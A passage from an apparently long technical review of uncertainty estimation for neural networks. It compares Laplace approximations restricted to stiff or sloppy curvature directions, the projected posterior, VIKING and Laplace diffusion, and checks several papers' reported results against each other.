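Their third test used the recurrent network that generates molecules as strings of characters. They generated 10,000 strings in each setting and counted how many described chemically valid molecules.

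| Directions | Summed loss | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| None (trained network) | 8,692 | 8,692 |
| 1 | 8,709 | 6,863 |
| 2 | 8,753 | 5,279 |
| 3 | 8,732 | 4,435 |

With three directions and the mean loss, the generator also produced longer strings, and some of the valid ones described chemically implausible molecules. Edeling and Coveney present the experiment as a sensitivity test. The trained generator was already reasonably well calibrated, so they did not expect the extra uncertainty to improve it.

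### Where the coverage comes from

Both columns of the molecule test use the same eigenvectors, so they differ in scale but not in subspace. Along a stiff direction, the mean-loss variance is about N/λ_i, so a typical sample raises the summed loss by ½λ_i × N/λ_i = N/2, or ½ per token. Three directions can add 1.5 per token, which is like dividing the typical probability of the correct token by 4.5. With the summed-loss variance, the same three directions add about 1.5 in total across all tokens. The quadratic approximation may well fail over steps as long as the mean-loss ones, but it makes the drop in valid molecules unsurprising.

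A similar calculation explains most of the regression results. As before, λ_i times the posterior variance measures how much a direction affects the linearised predictions for the training inputs. For a network with one output and noise variance σ², adding this up over the retained directions and multiplying by σ²/N gives the average variance of those predictions:

summed loss: (σ²/N) Σ_{i≤k} λ_i/(λ_i + α), which is at most kσ²/N

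mean loss: σ² Σ_{i≤k} λ_i/(λ_i + Nα), which is at most kσ²

The held-out observations contain measurement noise, but the intervals reflect only the variation between sampled networks. The intervals can therefore cover 90% of the observations only if the uncertainty about the weights is at least as large as the noise. In the linearised model, this requires about N directions with the summed loss and only one or two with the mean loss.

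The bound roughly predicts the linearised sine results. With 50 directions, the predictions have a standard deviation of at most 0.71σ when N is 100 and 0.22σ when N is 1,000. Intervals of ±2 standard deviations would then cover at most 84% and 35% of Gaussian noise, compared with the observed 75% and 40%. The bound holds exactly only for the training inputs. The sampled intervals reached 90% coverage with 31 and 43 directions because the network's nonlinearity widened them. The bound works less well for the concrete data, where it predicts about 30% coverage at 50 directions, compared with the observed 60%. Nonlinearity or non-Gaussian errors may explain the gap.

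The usual way to cover noisy observations is to add the noise variance σ² to the predictive variance. If a network's predictions were exactly right, the noise term alone would give the correct coverage. Jantre, Urban and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Active Subspaces for Effective and Scalable Uncertainty Quantification*, used the same concrete data and a network that outputs its own noise variance. Its 95% intervals covered 85% of the test observations with fixed weights, and 92% with a posterior in a small subspace. Most of the coverage therefore came from the noise term, and uncertainty about the weights added seven percentage points.

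The contrast between 2 directions and 31 or 43 thus comes mainly from inflating the stiff variances. Edeling and Coveney accept that a posterior should contract as data accumulate, and say that the standard scaling is not "intrinsically defective". They defend the mean loss as the more practical choice when k is small. But in the intervals it produces, uncertainty about the weights substitutes for measurement noise, and the intervals would stay about as wide if the dataset grew a thousandfold. These tests also do not show that the stiff directions are the right ones, since they include no other subspace at the same scale.

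### Stiff directions against other subspaces

Earlier work found that a posterior in a small subspace needs to be widened. In *Subspace Inference for Bayesian Deep Learning*, Izmailov, Maddox and colleagues (2019) built subspaces of two to ten dimensions and divided the log-likelihood by a temperature T. With T close to 1, the posterior was too narrow to improve on the single trained network. They used cross-validation to choose T, and settled on 5,000 for most of their image classifiers. Using the mean loss is equivalent to setting T to the number of training examples, which would be 50,000 for the CIFAR datasets.

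They also compared a subspace built from the principal components of the weights' path during further training with one built from random directions. Earlier studies had linked these principal components to the top Hessian eigenvectors. With ten dimensions on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, the principal components gave a test loss of 0.665 and an accuracy of 80.5%, while the random directions gave a loss of 0.686 and an accuracy of 80.2%.

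Jantre and colleagues looked for directions that strongly affect the output by averaging the outer product of the output's gradient with itself over training inputs and random weights near the trained ones. For a network with one output, this is proportional to the GGN averaged over nearby weights instead of computed at a single point. On the sine function, with more noise than in Edeling and Coveney's test, 20 such directions gave uncertainty bands close to those of a posterior over all the weights. Twenty principal components of the training path gave bands that were too narrow. The comparison favours sensitive directions, but Jantre and colleagues judged the bands only by eye.

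David's results are more mixed. His method samples along the 30 stiffest directions of a CIFAR-100 classifier, using curvature of the mean loss and a scale tuned on validation data. Averaged over five trained networks, it reduced the calibration error, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.096 to 0.013, compared with 0.028 for temperature scaling. The two methods' test losses were much closer, at 0.951 and 0.960. Random directions under the same prior gave a higher calibration error than the stiff ones but a slightly lower test loss in all five networks. On the larger ImageNet dataset, temperature scaling did better than David's method on both measures.

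### Choosing the subspace by its predictions

Faller and Martin (2026), in *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation*, keep the summed loss and ask which k directions best reproduce the predictions of the full Laplace posterior. Let J stack the Jacobians for a chosen set of inputs, and let Σ be the full posterior covariance. The linearised outputs then have covariance JΣJᵀ. Faller and Martin prove that the subspace whose output covariance comes closest to this, in total squared difference, is spanned by the columns of

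R = ΣJᵀU

where U contains the top k eigenvectors of JΣJᵀ. The covariance of the weights within that subspace is R(RᵀΣ⁻¹R)⁻¹Rᵀ.

The full Σ is usually out of reach, so their practical version works as follows:

1. Approximate Σ with Kronecker factors or a diagonal matrix.
2. Compute J for a sample of training inputs, such as 100 images. With ten classes, JΣJᵀ is then a 1,000×1,000 matrix.
3. Find its top k eigenvectors and use them to compute R.
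4. Calculate the variances within the subspace from the GGN itself, which requires inverting only a k×k matrix.

For regression with constant noise, the best subspace consists of the stiff directions when the chosen inputs are the whole training set. The columns of R are then multiples of the GGN's top eigenvectors, and the corresponding eigenvalues of JΣJᵀ are σ²λ_i/(λ_i + α), which keep the same order as the λ_i. This is a better justification for using the stiff directions than the claim that they carry the information from the data. The best subspace generally differs from the stiff one for classification, and for inputs outside the training set.

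A few directions are not enough at the standard scale, because every direction with λ_i far above α contributes nearly the same amount, σ², to the predictive variance. The k stiffest directions therefore account for only about k/γ of that variance when k is well below the effective dimensionality γ. In the earlier power-law example, γ is about 69,100, so the 100 stiffest directions would account for 0.14%.

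Faller and Martin therefore use tens to hundreds of dimensions. On a regression problem about red wine, they found 1 to 20 dimensions insufficient, which they connect with Izmailov and colleagues' need for a temperature. On FashionMNIST, 120 dimensions reduced the test loss from 0.293 to 0.248, whereas a posterior over the 120 largest individual weights reached only 0.292. Both posteriors used the same prior and no temperature, so this is much cleaner evidence that the choice of subspace matters. On CIFAR-10, the loss fell from 0.289 to 0.263 with 120 dimensions and to 0.256 with 1,000. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, 20 dimensions reduced the loss from 0.277 to 0.266 but 100 dimensions left it at 0.277, although these differences are within the standard errors.

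### Far from the data

The main objection to all these methods is that zero variance outside the subspace can produce false certainty about unfamiliar inputs. Take the linear model f = w1·x1 + w2·x2, where x2 was zero in every training example. The data determine w1 and leave w2 entirely to the prior. A posterior restricted to the stiff direction fixes w2 at its trained value, so it includes no uncertainty about the effect of x2. Inflating the variance of w1 doesn't help, because it increases the variance of f for familiar inputs but leaves it at zero for the input (0, 1).

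Faller and Martin prove more generally that, at the standard scale, no subspace can give any prediction more variance than the full Laplace posterior does. Switching to the mean loss can raise the variance above that limit, but it mostly multiplies the stiff variances by a common factor, which does little to separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones.

David's experiments allow a rough check, since he measured how well each method's uncertainty separates CIFAR-100 images from photographs of house numbers, which the classifiers had never seen. The score is the probability that a random unfamiliar image receives a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one. It was 0.867 for his method, 0.870 for temperature scaling and 0.849 for the trained network alone. A linearised Laplace posterior over the last layer scored 0.903, although it was badly calibrated on familiar images. With only five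 networks, the smaller differences could be chance, but variance along the stiff directions gave no clear advantage over a single fitted temperature.

One reply is that directions that matter on the training data often matter elsewhere too. Izmailov and colleagues trained a small regression network on three separate clusters of inputs. Uncertainty grew away from the clusters, as it should, in a ten-dimensional subspace of principal components, but hardly grew in a random subspace of the same size. So a small subspace need not give overconfident predictions everywhere, although it would still omit a direction that never affected the training outputs.

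Faller and Martin tested their method on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Some had impulse noise, which sets random pixels to extreme values. On these images, the method with 200 dimensions reduced the test loss from 1.861 to 1.660. The calibration error fell from 0.233 to 0.203, so most of the overconfidence remained.

David also allows some movement outside the stiff subspace. His full method builds a short path that starts perpendicular to the stiff directions, then samples noise in the stiff directions around each of 40 points along it. The path added almost nothing for the CIFAR-100 classifiers, but for networks fine-tuned on a small dataset it more than doubled the variance between sampled predictions without changing the test loss.

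A more direct remedy is to take unfamiliar inputs into account when choosing the subspace. Faller and Martin's theorem holds for any set of inputs and needs no labels. In the linear model with α = 1 and a curvature of 100 along w1, the full posterior gives the prediction a variance of about 0.01 at (1, 0) and 1 at (0, 1). If those two inputs define J and k = 1, the best direction is w2, the sloppy one.

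## The view that the variance belongs in the sloppy directions

When the training labels contain almost no noise, the data fix the weights along the stiff directions almost completely, and the remaining uncertainty concerns what the data cannot determine. Miani, Roy and Hauberg (2024), in *Bayes without Underfitting*, take this idea to its limit. They give the stiff directions no variance at all and every direction in the null space the same variance:

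w ~ N(w*, α⁻¹UUᵀ)

The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the null space of the GGN. Miani and colleagues call this distribution the projected posterior because projecting ordinary Gaussian noise onto the null space produces a sample from it.

The projected posterior is the Laplace posterior in the limit of noise-free labels. For squared error, every λ_i is inversely proportional to the noise variance. As the noise shrinks, the variance 1/(λ_i + α) falls to zero wherever λ_i is positive and stays at 1/α wherever λ_i is zero. Marco Miani's PhD thesis, *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), shows that the projected posterior is exact for a linear model with noise-free labels. This requires the trained weights to fit those labels perfectly, since otherwise the mean must also move to correct the remaining errors.

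In the two-weight network at (1, 1) with α = 1, the same noise z = (1, 0.5) has the component (0.25, −0.25) along the sloppy direction, so the sampled weights are (1.25, 0.75). The linearised prediction at x = 1 remains exactly 1, but the real network's prediction is 0.94.

### What the projection guarantees

The proof that training predictions stay the same takes only a few lines. Let v be any vector in the null space, so that Gv = 0, where G is the GGN. Then

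0 = vᵀGv = Σ_n (J_n v)ᵀ Λ_n (J_n v)

No term in the sum can be negative, so every term is zero. For squared error, Λ_n is a positive multiple of the identity, so J_n v = 0 and the linearised output f(x_n; w*) + J_n v equals the trained network's output. For a softmax classifier, a term is also zero when J_n v adds the same constant to all outputs, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

For a new input x with Jacobian J(x), the variance summed over the outputs is

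α⁻¹ ‖J(x)U‖²

It is positive exactly when some row of J(x) is not a linear combination of the rows of the training Jacobians. Equivalently, adding J(x) to the stacked training Jacobians must raise their rank, which is how Miani and colleagues state the condition. They cite theoretical work showing that it holds with high probability under reasonable assumptions.

The linear model f = w1·x1 + w2·x2, with x2 = 0 throughout training, meets the condition. Its null space is the w2 axis, and the variance of a prediction is x2²/α. The two-weight network fails the condition. Its Jacobian at any x is x·(1, 1), a multiple of the training Jacobian, so the linearised variance is zero at every x.

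Miani and colleagues conclude that predictive variance is higher for unfamiliar inputs than for training inputs. It is also higher for ordinary test inputs, since they too are absent from the training set. Detecting unfamiliar inputs requires the variance to be higher for them than for ordinary test inputs, and the theorems do not establish this.

Their title refers to a common complaint that Bayesian predictions fit the training data worse than the trained network does. They prove that the linearised Laplace posterior has positive variance on every training input if the training Jacobian has no zero singular values, and conclude that it underfits. But they define underfitting as a change in the average prediction, and the average linearised output is f(x; w*) for any Gaussian centred on w*, so variance in these outputs doesn't cause underfitting by their definition. Their conclusion makes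 more sense for classifiers, where variance in the outputs also changes the average probabilities.

### Sampling by alternating projections

The null space may have millions of dimensions, so storing U is out of the question. One alternative is to compute the stiff eigenvectors, for instance with Lanczos, and subtract the noise along them. Miani and colleagues avoid eigenvectors altogether. The GGN is a sum over mini-batches, and none of its terms can have negative curvature. By the argument above, a vector is in the null space of the sum only if it is in the null space of every batch. The full null space is therefore the intersection of the batches' null spaces, and their algorithm reaches it by projecting onto one after another:

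1. Split the training data into batches of S examples. For each batch b, let M_b stack the matrices Λ_n^{1/2} J_n, giving S·O rows.
2. Compute and store the inverse of M_b M_bᵀ, or its pseudo-inverse if the matrix is singular. It has only S·O rows and columns.
3. Draw v from N(0, α⁻¹I).
4. For each batch in turn, replace v with v − M_bᵀ(M_b M_bᵀ)⁻¹M_b v. This removes the part of v that would change the predictions for that batch.
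5. Repeat step 4 until v settles, then return w* + v.

One sweep through the batches is rarely enough, because correcting v for one batch can undo the correction for an earlier one. John von Neumann proved that alternating projections onto two subspaces converge to the projection onto their intersection, and later work extended the result to more than two subspaces.

The speed of convergence depends on the angles between the gradients of different batches. Miani and colleagues state that the error after t sweeps is at most cᵗ, where c is the product of cos²θ_b over the batches and θ_b is the smallest angle between batch b and any other. This bound is too low. For two batches with one row each, at an angle θ, their c is cos⁴θ, but the exact error is cos^(2t−1)θ, which shrinks by a factor of only cos²θ per sweep. At an angle of 10°, reducing the error a hundredfold takes 151 sweeps, not the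 76 that their bound implies.

Nearly parallel gradients also produce weak curvature. If two gradients have length one and the angle between them is θ, the smaller eigenvalue of their GGN is 1 − cos θ. The table shows the largest fraction of the unwanted noise that can remain.

| Angle | Smaller eigenvalue | Left after 15 sweeps | Left after 1,000 sweeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.015 | 64% | Almost none |
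| 1° | 0.00015 | 99.6% | 74% |

Stopping early leaves noise in weakly curved directions, so the number of sweeps roughly determines how small a curvature counts as zero. Miani and colleagues used 1,000 iterations for their small image classifiers and 15 for their largest network.

The algorithm stores about P + N·S·O² numbers. For CIFAR-10 with S = 16, the inverses take up 80 million numbers, or 0.32 GB. Each sweep takes about as much computation as an epoch of training, and the small classifiers needed 30 samples each. If every iteration was a full sweep, the samples for each classifier took the equivalent of 30,000 epochs. A thousand Lanczos products take about 2,000, and can then supply any number of samples.

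### Preserving the loss instead of the outputs

With 1,000 classes and a million images, the stored inverses would take 64 terabytes. For such networks, Miani and colleagues replace the O rows for each example with a single row, the gradient of that example's loss. The inverses then take 64 megabytes. The resulting "loss-projected" posterior keeps the loss on each training example constant to first order, but the network's predictions on those examples can change.

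Keeping a classifier's loss constant means keeping the probability of the correct label constant while the other probabilities move. Miani and colleagues argue that this improves calibration. If the network confidently misclassifies an image, the samples spread the misplaced confidence over several wrong classes.

The empirical Fisher matrix is built from the loss gradients, and it is zero at (1, 1) in the two-weight network. Every direction there is in its null space, so the stiff direction gets the full prior variance. The failure is less extreme for a classifier, because its gradients are never exactly zero and the projection does not depend on their length. But with ten classes, each image still imposes one constraint instead of nine.

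### The best prior precision

The projected posterior has only one adjustable number, α, and the marginal likelihood gives a simple formula for it. Suppose the GGN has r non-zero eigenvalues, all far above α. Then log(1 + λ_i/α) is close to log λ_i − log α, and the terms of the log marginal likelihood that depend on α are

−(α/2)‖w*‖² + (r/2) log α

The derivative is −½‖w*‖² + r/(2α). Setting it to zero gives

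α = r/‖w*‖²

The second derivative, −r/(2α²), is negative, so this is a maximum. It is MacKay's condition with every direction of non-zero curvature counted as fully determined.

In Lemma 3.4, Miani and colleagues give the best prior precision α as ‖w*‖²/r, but the derivative in their proof leads to the reciprocal, r/‖w*‖². The printed expression is the best prior variance. For the two-weight network, r = 1 and ‖w*‖² = 2, so the correct α is 0.5 and the printed one is 2. With r = 500,000 and ‖w*‖² = 5,000, the correct α is 100 and the printed one is 0.01, which would make the variance 10,000 times too large.

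It is unclear which value of α the experiments used. The paper refers to the printed formula, while Miani's thesis reproduces the same results table and gives α = 1. The choice affects confidence and test loss, but not how well the linearised output variance separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, because α multiplies every variance by the same factor.

Even the correct formula can overestimate α when the spectrum has a long tail. For the earlier power law, λ_i = 10⁵/i, with 500,000 non-zero eigenvalues, the effective dimensionality at α = 10 is about 39,000. Replacing it with the rank would make α about 13 times too large.

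### Results for the projected posterior

The table gives the results for a residual network on CIFAR-10. The last two columns show how well each method separates CIFAR-10 test images from photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and from CIFAR-100 images, measured by AUROC, the same score used in David's experiments.

| Method | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Test loss | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
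|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 89.4% | 95.2% | 0.422 | 0.874 | 0.816 |
| Projected | 89.4% | 95.2% | 0.422 | 0.881 | 0.836 |
| Loss-projected | 85.5% | 70.1% | 2.643 | 0.863 | 0.800 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 89.4% | 94.4% | 0.406 | 0.811 | 0.801 |
| Diagonal Laplace | 87.2% | 93.4% | 0.465 | 0.836 | 0.806 |
| SWAG | 86.5% | 91.4% | 0.445 | 0.798 | 0.782 |

The projected posterior keeps the trained network's accuracy and its overconfidence. The loss-projected posterior overcorrects, with a mean confidence 15 percentage points below its accuracy and a test loss six times as high. In this experiment, keeping the training losses constant to first order did not preserve the quality of the test predictions.

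The calibration errors that Miani and colleagues report for these small classifiers cannot be right. On MNIST, the trained network has an accuracy of 97.7% and a mean confidence of 98.1%. Its correct answers can contribute at most 0.019 to the calibration error and its wrong answers at most 0.023, so the error cannot exceed 0.042, but the reported value is 0.787. The gap between mean confidence and accuracy is a cruder measure, but its values are possible.

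The gains in detection are small on CIFAR-10 and much larger on FashionMNIST. For a network trained on clothing and shown handwritten digits, the AUROC was 0.714 for the trained network alone, 0.861 for the projected posterior and 0.914 for the loss-projected one. Last-layer Laplace scored 0.768 and SWAG 0.685. Comparisons with the trained network mix two kinds of score, because its uncertainty comes from its highest class probability, while the other methods use the variance of the outputs.

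A test on photographs of faces comes closer to isolating the effect of the projection. Miani and colleagues trained a network with 3.9 million weights on the CelebA dataset after removing all images of people who were bald, wore eyeglasses or had a mustache. They then measured how well each method flagged images of the missing groups as unfamiliar.

| Method | Bald | Eyeglasses | Mustache |
|---|---|---|---|
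| Highest output of the trained network | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Diagonal Laplace | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Low-rank Laplace, 300 eigenvectors | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Projected, alternating projections | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Projected, 300 Lanczos eigenvectors | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Loss-projected | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.62 |

Low-rank Laplace and the Lanczos version of the projected posterior score the same to two decimals. Both give the sloppy directions the full prior variance, and they differ only in the stiff directions, where Laplace gives a small variance and the projected posterior gives none. The test therefore supports putting variance in the sloppy directions but shows no benefit from removing it from the stiff ones.

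The largest network in the paper is a Swin transformer, an image classifier with 28 million weights, trained on ImageNet. With five samples from the loss-projected posterior, the calibration error fell from 0.136 to 0.107, and these figures are at least consistent with the reported accuracy and confidence. But accuracy also fell, from 72.6% to 71.6%, and the test loss rose from 1.358 to 1.427. The AUROC against Places365, a collection of scene photographs, rose only from 0.751 to 0.756. The experiment shows that the method can run on a network this large, which Miani and colleagues describe as the experiment's main point, but it doesn't show that the method is worth running.

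Miani's thesis uses sketched Lanczos to compute scores for a Swin transformer with 200 million weights, using only the memory needed to store three weight vectors. The training data left out eight ImageNet classes, and the AUROC for detecting them ranged from 0.37 for odometers to 0.83 for volcanoes. Low-rank Laplace with the same memory did worse on seven of the eight.

With so little memory, the score can be worse than chance. For a network with 15,000 weights trained on MNIST, its AUROC for detecting images of clothing was 0.26. Low-rank Laplace scored 0.27, while diagonal Laplace and an ensemble both scored 0.94. The score is the squared length of the part of J(x) outside the stiff subspace. It probably does badly here because the method removes only a few directions, so the score mostly measures the length of J(x), which can be smaller for unfamiliar images.

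### VIKING: one variance for each subspace

Fadel, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *VIKING*, restore some variance to the complement of the null space and learn it during training. Their posterior has two variances:

w ~ N(ŵ, σ₀² UUᵀ + σ₁² (I − UUᵀ))

Here σ₀² applies in the null space and σ₁² in all other directions. This is the purest form of the idea that sloppy directions should have a large variance and stiff ones a small one. Training adjusts the mean ŵ and both variances to maximise

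E[log p(labels | w)] − β·KL(posterior ‖ prior)

The first term is the log-probability of the training labels, averaged over samples of the weights. The second term penalises divergence from the prior, with strength β. When β = 1, the expression is the standard objective of variational inference, a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood.

Fadel and colleagues tie the prior variance to the null-space variance, so that 1/α = σ₀². If the null space has R dimensions, the divergence becomes

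KL = ½ [(P − R)(ασ₁² − 1 − log(ασ₁²)) + α‖ŵ‖²]

The R null-space directions contribute to the bracket only through α. Fadel and colleagues estimate R by taking the inner product of a random vector with its projection onto the null space. This inner product equals R on average.

For a quadratic loss, the best σ₁² has a closed form. Noise of this size raises the expected loss by ½σ₁² times the sum of the eigenvalues. Balancing this against the divergence, with the mean and α held fixed, gives

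σ₁² = 1/(α + λ̄/β)

where λ̄ is the average of the non-zero eigenvalues. With β = 1, this is the Laplace variance with one average curvature in place of all the λ_i. In the power-law example with 500,000 non-zero eigenvalues, λ̄ is about 2.7, so σ₁² would be 0.08 when α is 10. The correct variance along the stiffest direction is 0.00001.

Fadel and colleagues set β between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁸ in their main experiments, because the divergence otherwise tended to dominate. With their CIFAR-10 value, 10⁻⁶, the same example gives σ₁² ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁷, and the posterior is almost the projected one. If the code averages the loss over examples instead of summing it, the standard weight would be 1/N, or 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is still 20 times larger than this β. The variances therefore depend on tuning as well as Bayesian inference.

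Sampling is harder than before, because every training step moves ŵ and so changes the null space. Instead of sweeping through the whole dataset at each step, Fadel and colleagues keep one noise vector and update it with each batch:

ε_new = Π_b (√ρ·ε_old + √(1 − ρ)·η)

Here η is fresh Gaussian noise, Π_b projects onto the current batch's null space, and ρ sets how much of the old vector to keep. With ρ = 0.5, the value used for CIFAR-10, half of the variance before each projection is fresh noise that no earlier batch has constrained. The samples used in training therefore mostly satisfy the constraints from the most recent batches rather than those from the full dataset. On FashionMNIST, removing the fresh noise gave the highest training accuracy but worse test results.

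For image classification, VIKING uses loss gradients, as the loss-projected posterior does. It computes each projection with ten steps of conjugate gradients, an iterative method that needs only matrix-vector products. These steps make each training step take several times as much computation as usual. Training starts with 20 to 100 epochs of ordinary optimisation.

The table compares VIKING with IVON, a variational method that learns a separate variance for each weight. The network used for Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, had 21.8 million weights.

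| Dataset | Method | Accuracy | Test loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Trained network | 82.4% | 0.536 | 0.075 |
| CIFAR-10 | VIKING | 87.7% | 0.407 | 0.041 |
| CIFAR-10 | IVON | 83.5% | 0.817 | 0.086 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ensemble of five | 91.9% | 0.486 | 0.064 |
| Imagenette | Trained network | 85.2% | 0.481 | 0.084 |
| Imagenette | VIKING | 88.7% | 0.403 | 0.077 |
| Imagenette | IVON | 87.6% | 0.656 | 0.069 |

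The gain of five percentage points in accuracy on CIFAR-10 may be largely due to a weak baseline. A similar residual network reached 89.4% with ordinary training in Miani and colleagues' experiments. Fadel and colleagues also copied several baselines from that paper, including last-layer Laplace, whose accuracy of 89.4% and test loss of 0.406 are at least as good as VIKING's. The copied rows include the impossible calibration errors. VIKING's reported calibration error on MNIST, 0.096, is also impossible, since it can be at most 0.017 given VIKING's accuracy and confidence.

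VIKING detects unfamiliar images well. When trained on MNIST and tested on images of clothing, it had an AUROC of 0.972, compared with 0.948 for IVON and 0.928 for the trained network. With the datasets swapped, it scored 0.898, below the loss-projected posterior's 0.914 but far above the trained network's 0.728. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, VIKING scored 0.805, last-layer Laplace 0.801 and the trained network 0.778.

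### Noisy labels

The argument for zero variance in the stiff directions fails when the labels are noisy. Suppose a regression network fits every noisy measurement exactly. Its prediction at each training input contains that measurement's error, which has standard deviation σ, but the projected posterior gives the prediction zero variance. Adding the noise variance σ² still leaves the intervals too narrow. A new measurement at the same input has its own error, so the difference between it and the prediction has standard deviation 1.41σ. An interval meant to cover 95% of new measurements would cover only about 83%. A Laplace posterior with a weak prior would add nearly σ² for the uncertainty about the weights, which would make the width about right.

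Miani and colleagues acknowledge that they have not resolved the case of noisy data. Hauberg gives the same caveat about the method in *Bayesian deep learning*, slides for an August 2026 PhD school at the Technical University of Denmark. VIKING can in principle handle noise through the variance σ₁², but when β is very small, the training objective pushes σ₁² towards zero.

### Where the null space begins

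Without a gap in the spectrum, the null space depends on the choice of cut-off. In the power-law example with α = 10, 490,000 of the 500,000 non-zero eigenvalues lie below α. The data constrain each of those directions less than the prior does, so the Laplace posterior keeps more than half of the prior variance there, while the exact projected posterior keeps none.

Miani and colleagues prove that the two covariances differ by at most 1/(τ + α) in any direction, where τ is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue. This bound is well below the prior variance only if τ is far above α. Here τ is 0.2 and α is 10, so the bound is 0.098, almost as large as the prior variance of 0.1.

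In discussing which eigenvalues should count as zero, Miani's thesis argues that a low-rank approximation should capture most of the relevant information because the eigenvalues decay quickly. The decay was roughly exponential in its tests on networks with 15,000 to 300,000 weights, but an exponential decay also has no gap where a cut-off could go. Any cut-off therefore makes the variance jump between zero and 1/α for two directions with nearly equal curvature, a jump that the Laplace formula avoids.

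Some of the networks tested may have almost no exact null space. Fadel and colleagues' MNIST network has 44,426 weights and 60,000 training images, so even one loss gradient per image gives enough gradients to rule out every direction. The GGN still has some exact null directions, such as adding the same amount to every output bias, but moving along that direction changes no prediction on any input. In that case, any useful variance must come from directions with small but non-zero curvature, which a finite number of projections has not fully removed.

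In the DTU slides, Hauberg calls the projected posterior "the dumbest Bayesian approximation" and says it appears to be the best in its class at detecting unfamiliar inputs. But he also writes that "we currently do not recommend our own stuff". He presents the remark as a warning that the problem is hard and that Bayesian approximations for neural networks fail most of the time. He does not identify a specific flaw in the projected posterior or withdraw any result.

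## How far a network can move along a sloppy direction

A large variance along a sloppy direction produces long steps, but curvature describes the loss only close to the trained weights. The Laplace posterior and the null-space posteriors therefore rely on the loss staying flat across a typical step. A posterior restricted to the stiff directions, at the standard scale, produces much shorter steps, so it hardly depends on the loss staying flat far from the trained weights.

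For the two-weight network, we can calculate exactly what a long step does. A step of length t along the sloppy direction leads from (1, 1) to (1 + t/√2, 1 − t/√2), and the prediction at x = 1 becomes

(1 + t/√2)(1 − t/√2) = 1 − t²/2

With α = 1, the standard deviation in this direction is 1, and a step of that length halves the prediction. The resulting error is five times the noise level, which makes the observed label about 270,000 times less probable. Steps in the opposite direction also lower the prediction, so the errors do not cancel. The average prediction over the Laplace posterior is about 0.50 instead of 1.

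Researchers call this underfitting. Edeling and Coveney stress that the problem is mainly a shift in the average prediction when local weight samples pass through a nonlinear network, rather than a lack of flexibility in the Gaussian. Linearised prediction keeps the average at exactly 1. Miani's 2026 thesis still lists severe underfitting as a known problem of the Laplace approximation.

A larger α shortens the steps. Raising it to 20 after training would bring the average prediction back to about 0.975 but also remove 95% of the variance in the sloppy direction. Roy and colleagues report the same trade-off in real networks, where a high prior precision reduces underfitting but leaves almost no predictive uncertainty.

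The two-weight network can still move a long way without any loss of fit if its weights follow the curve w1·w2 = 1, where every point fits the data exactly. The point (2, ½) is on this curve and is 1.12 from (1, 1), further than the step that halved the prediction. The sloppy direction is only the tangent to the curve at (1, 1).

### Curved surfaces of equivalent networks

Roy and colleagues extend this explanation to larger networks. If the stacked training Jacobian has full rank and P exceeds N·O, the weight vectors that give the same training predictions form a smooth surface. The null space of the GGN is tangent to this surface at the trained weights. Samples from a Gaussian spread along the tangent, so they leave the surface where it bends. Linearising the network replaces the surface with its tangent, so the same samples keep the training predictions unchanged. The linearised network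 can therefore give better predictions, even though it is a cruder model.

The number of sloppy directions can make the problem worse. To second order, the average output shifts by

½ Σ_i (u_iᵀ ∇²f u_i) / (λ_i + α)

where u_i is the eigenvector with eigenvalue λ_i. Each term is the bend in the output along one direction multiplied by the variance there. In the two-weight network, the sloppy direction contributes −0.5 and the stiff one only 0.0025. In a large network, hundreds of thousands of sloppy directions contribute, and even slight bends can add up to a large shift if they mostly have the same sign.

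The shift also depends on which of several equivalent weight vectors training finds. The two-weight network computes the same function at (2, ½) as at (1, 1), but the Laplace posterior with α = 1 gives an average prediction of 0.76 at (2, ½) and 0.50 at (1, 1).

Roy and colleagues tested their explanation by splitting the posterior samples for a small regression network into a null-space part and the rest. The null-space part caused the poor fit to the training data. They also varied the rank of the GGN for a small convolutional network on MNIST by computing the matrix from training subsets of different sizes. As the rank rose and the null space shrank, the sampled networks became more accurate on the training data.

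The rank experiment is the weaker evidence, because adding images to the GGN also raises the eigenvalues that were already positive. This narrows the posterior in the stiff directions too, which could account for part of the improvement. Splitting the samples avoids this ambiguity.

The explanation also accounts for why Roy and colleagues saw less benefit from linearisation when they used a diagonal approximation. Noise in the null space of the true GGN doesn't change the linearised outputs, but a diagonal approximation spreads its variance along other directions, where noise does change them.

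### A random walk with changing directions

To sample from the real network without underfitting, Roy and colleagues replace the single Gaussian step with a random walk, which they call Laplace diffusion:

1. Start at the trained weights.
2. Compute the top k eigenvectors of the GGN at the current weights.
3. Take a small random step along those eigenvectors, with a variance proportional to 1/(λ_i + α) in each direction.
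4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and use the final weights as one sample.

They compared the walk with the two kinds of Laplace prediction, using a network with 44,000 weights for MNIST and FashionMNIST and one with 272,378 weights for CIFAR-10. All three methods used the same prior precision, which was tuned for sampled Laplace. The table gives the test losses from their appendix.

| Method | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
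|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.042 | 0.279 | 0.333 |
| Sampled Laplace | 3.669 | 4.507 | 0.997 |
| Linearised Laplace | 0.295 | 0.423 | 0.614 |
| Laplace diffusion | 0.040 | 0.275 | 0.403 |

(The main text gives the diffusion a loss of 0.001 on FashionMNIST. This is impossible at its accuracy of 90.6%, because the errors alone contribute at least 0.065.)

Sampled Laplace had an accuracy of 9.8% on FashionMNIST, no better than guessing. It did less badly on CIFAR-10 because Roy and colleagues used a large prior precision there, which they needed to get meaningful samples.

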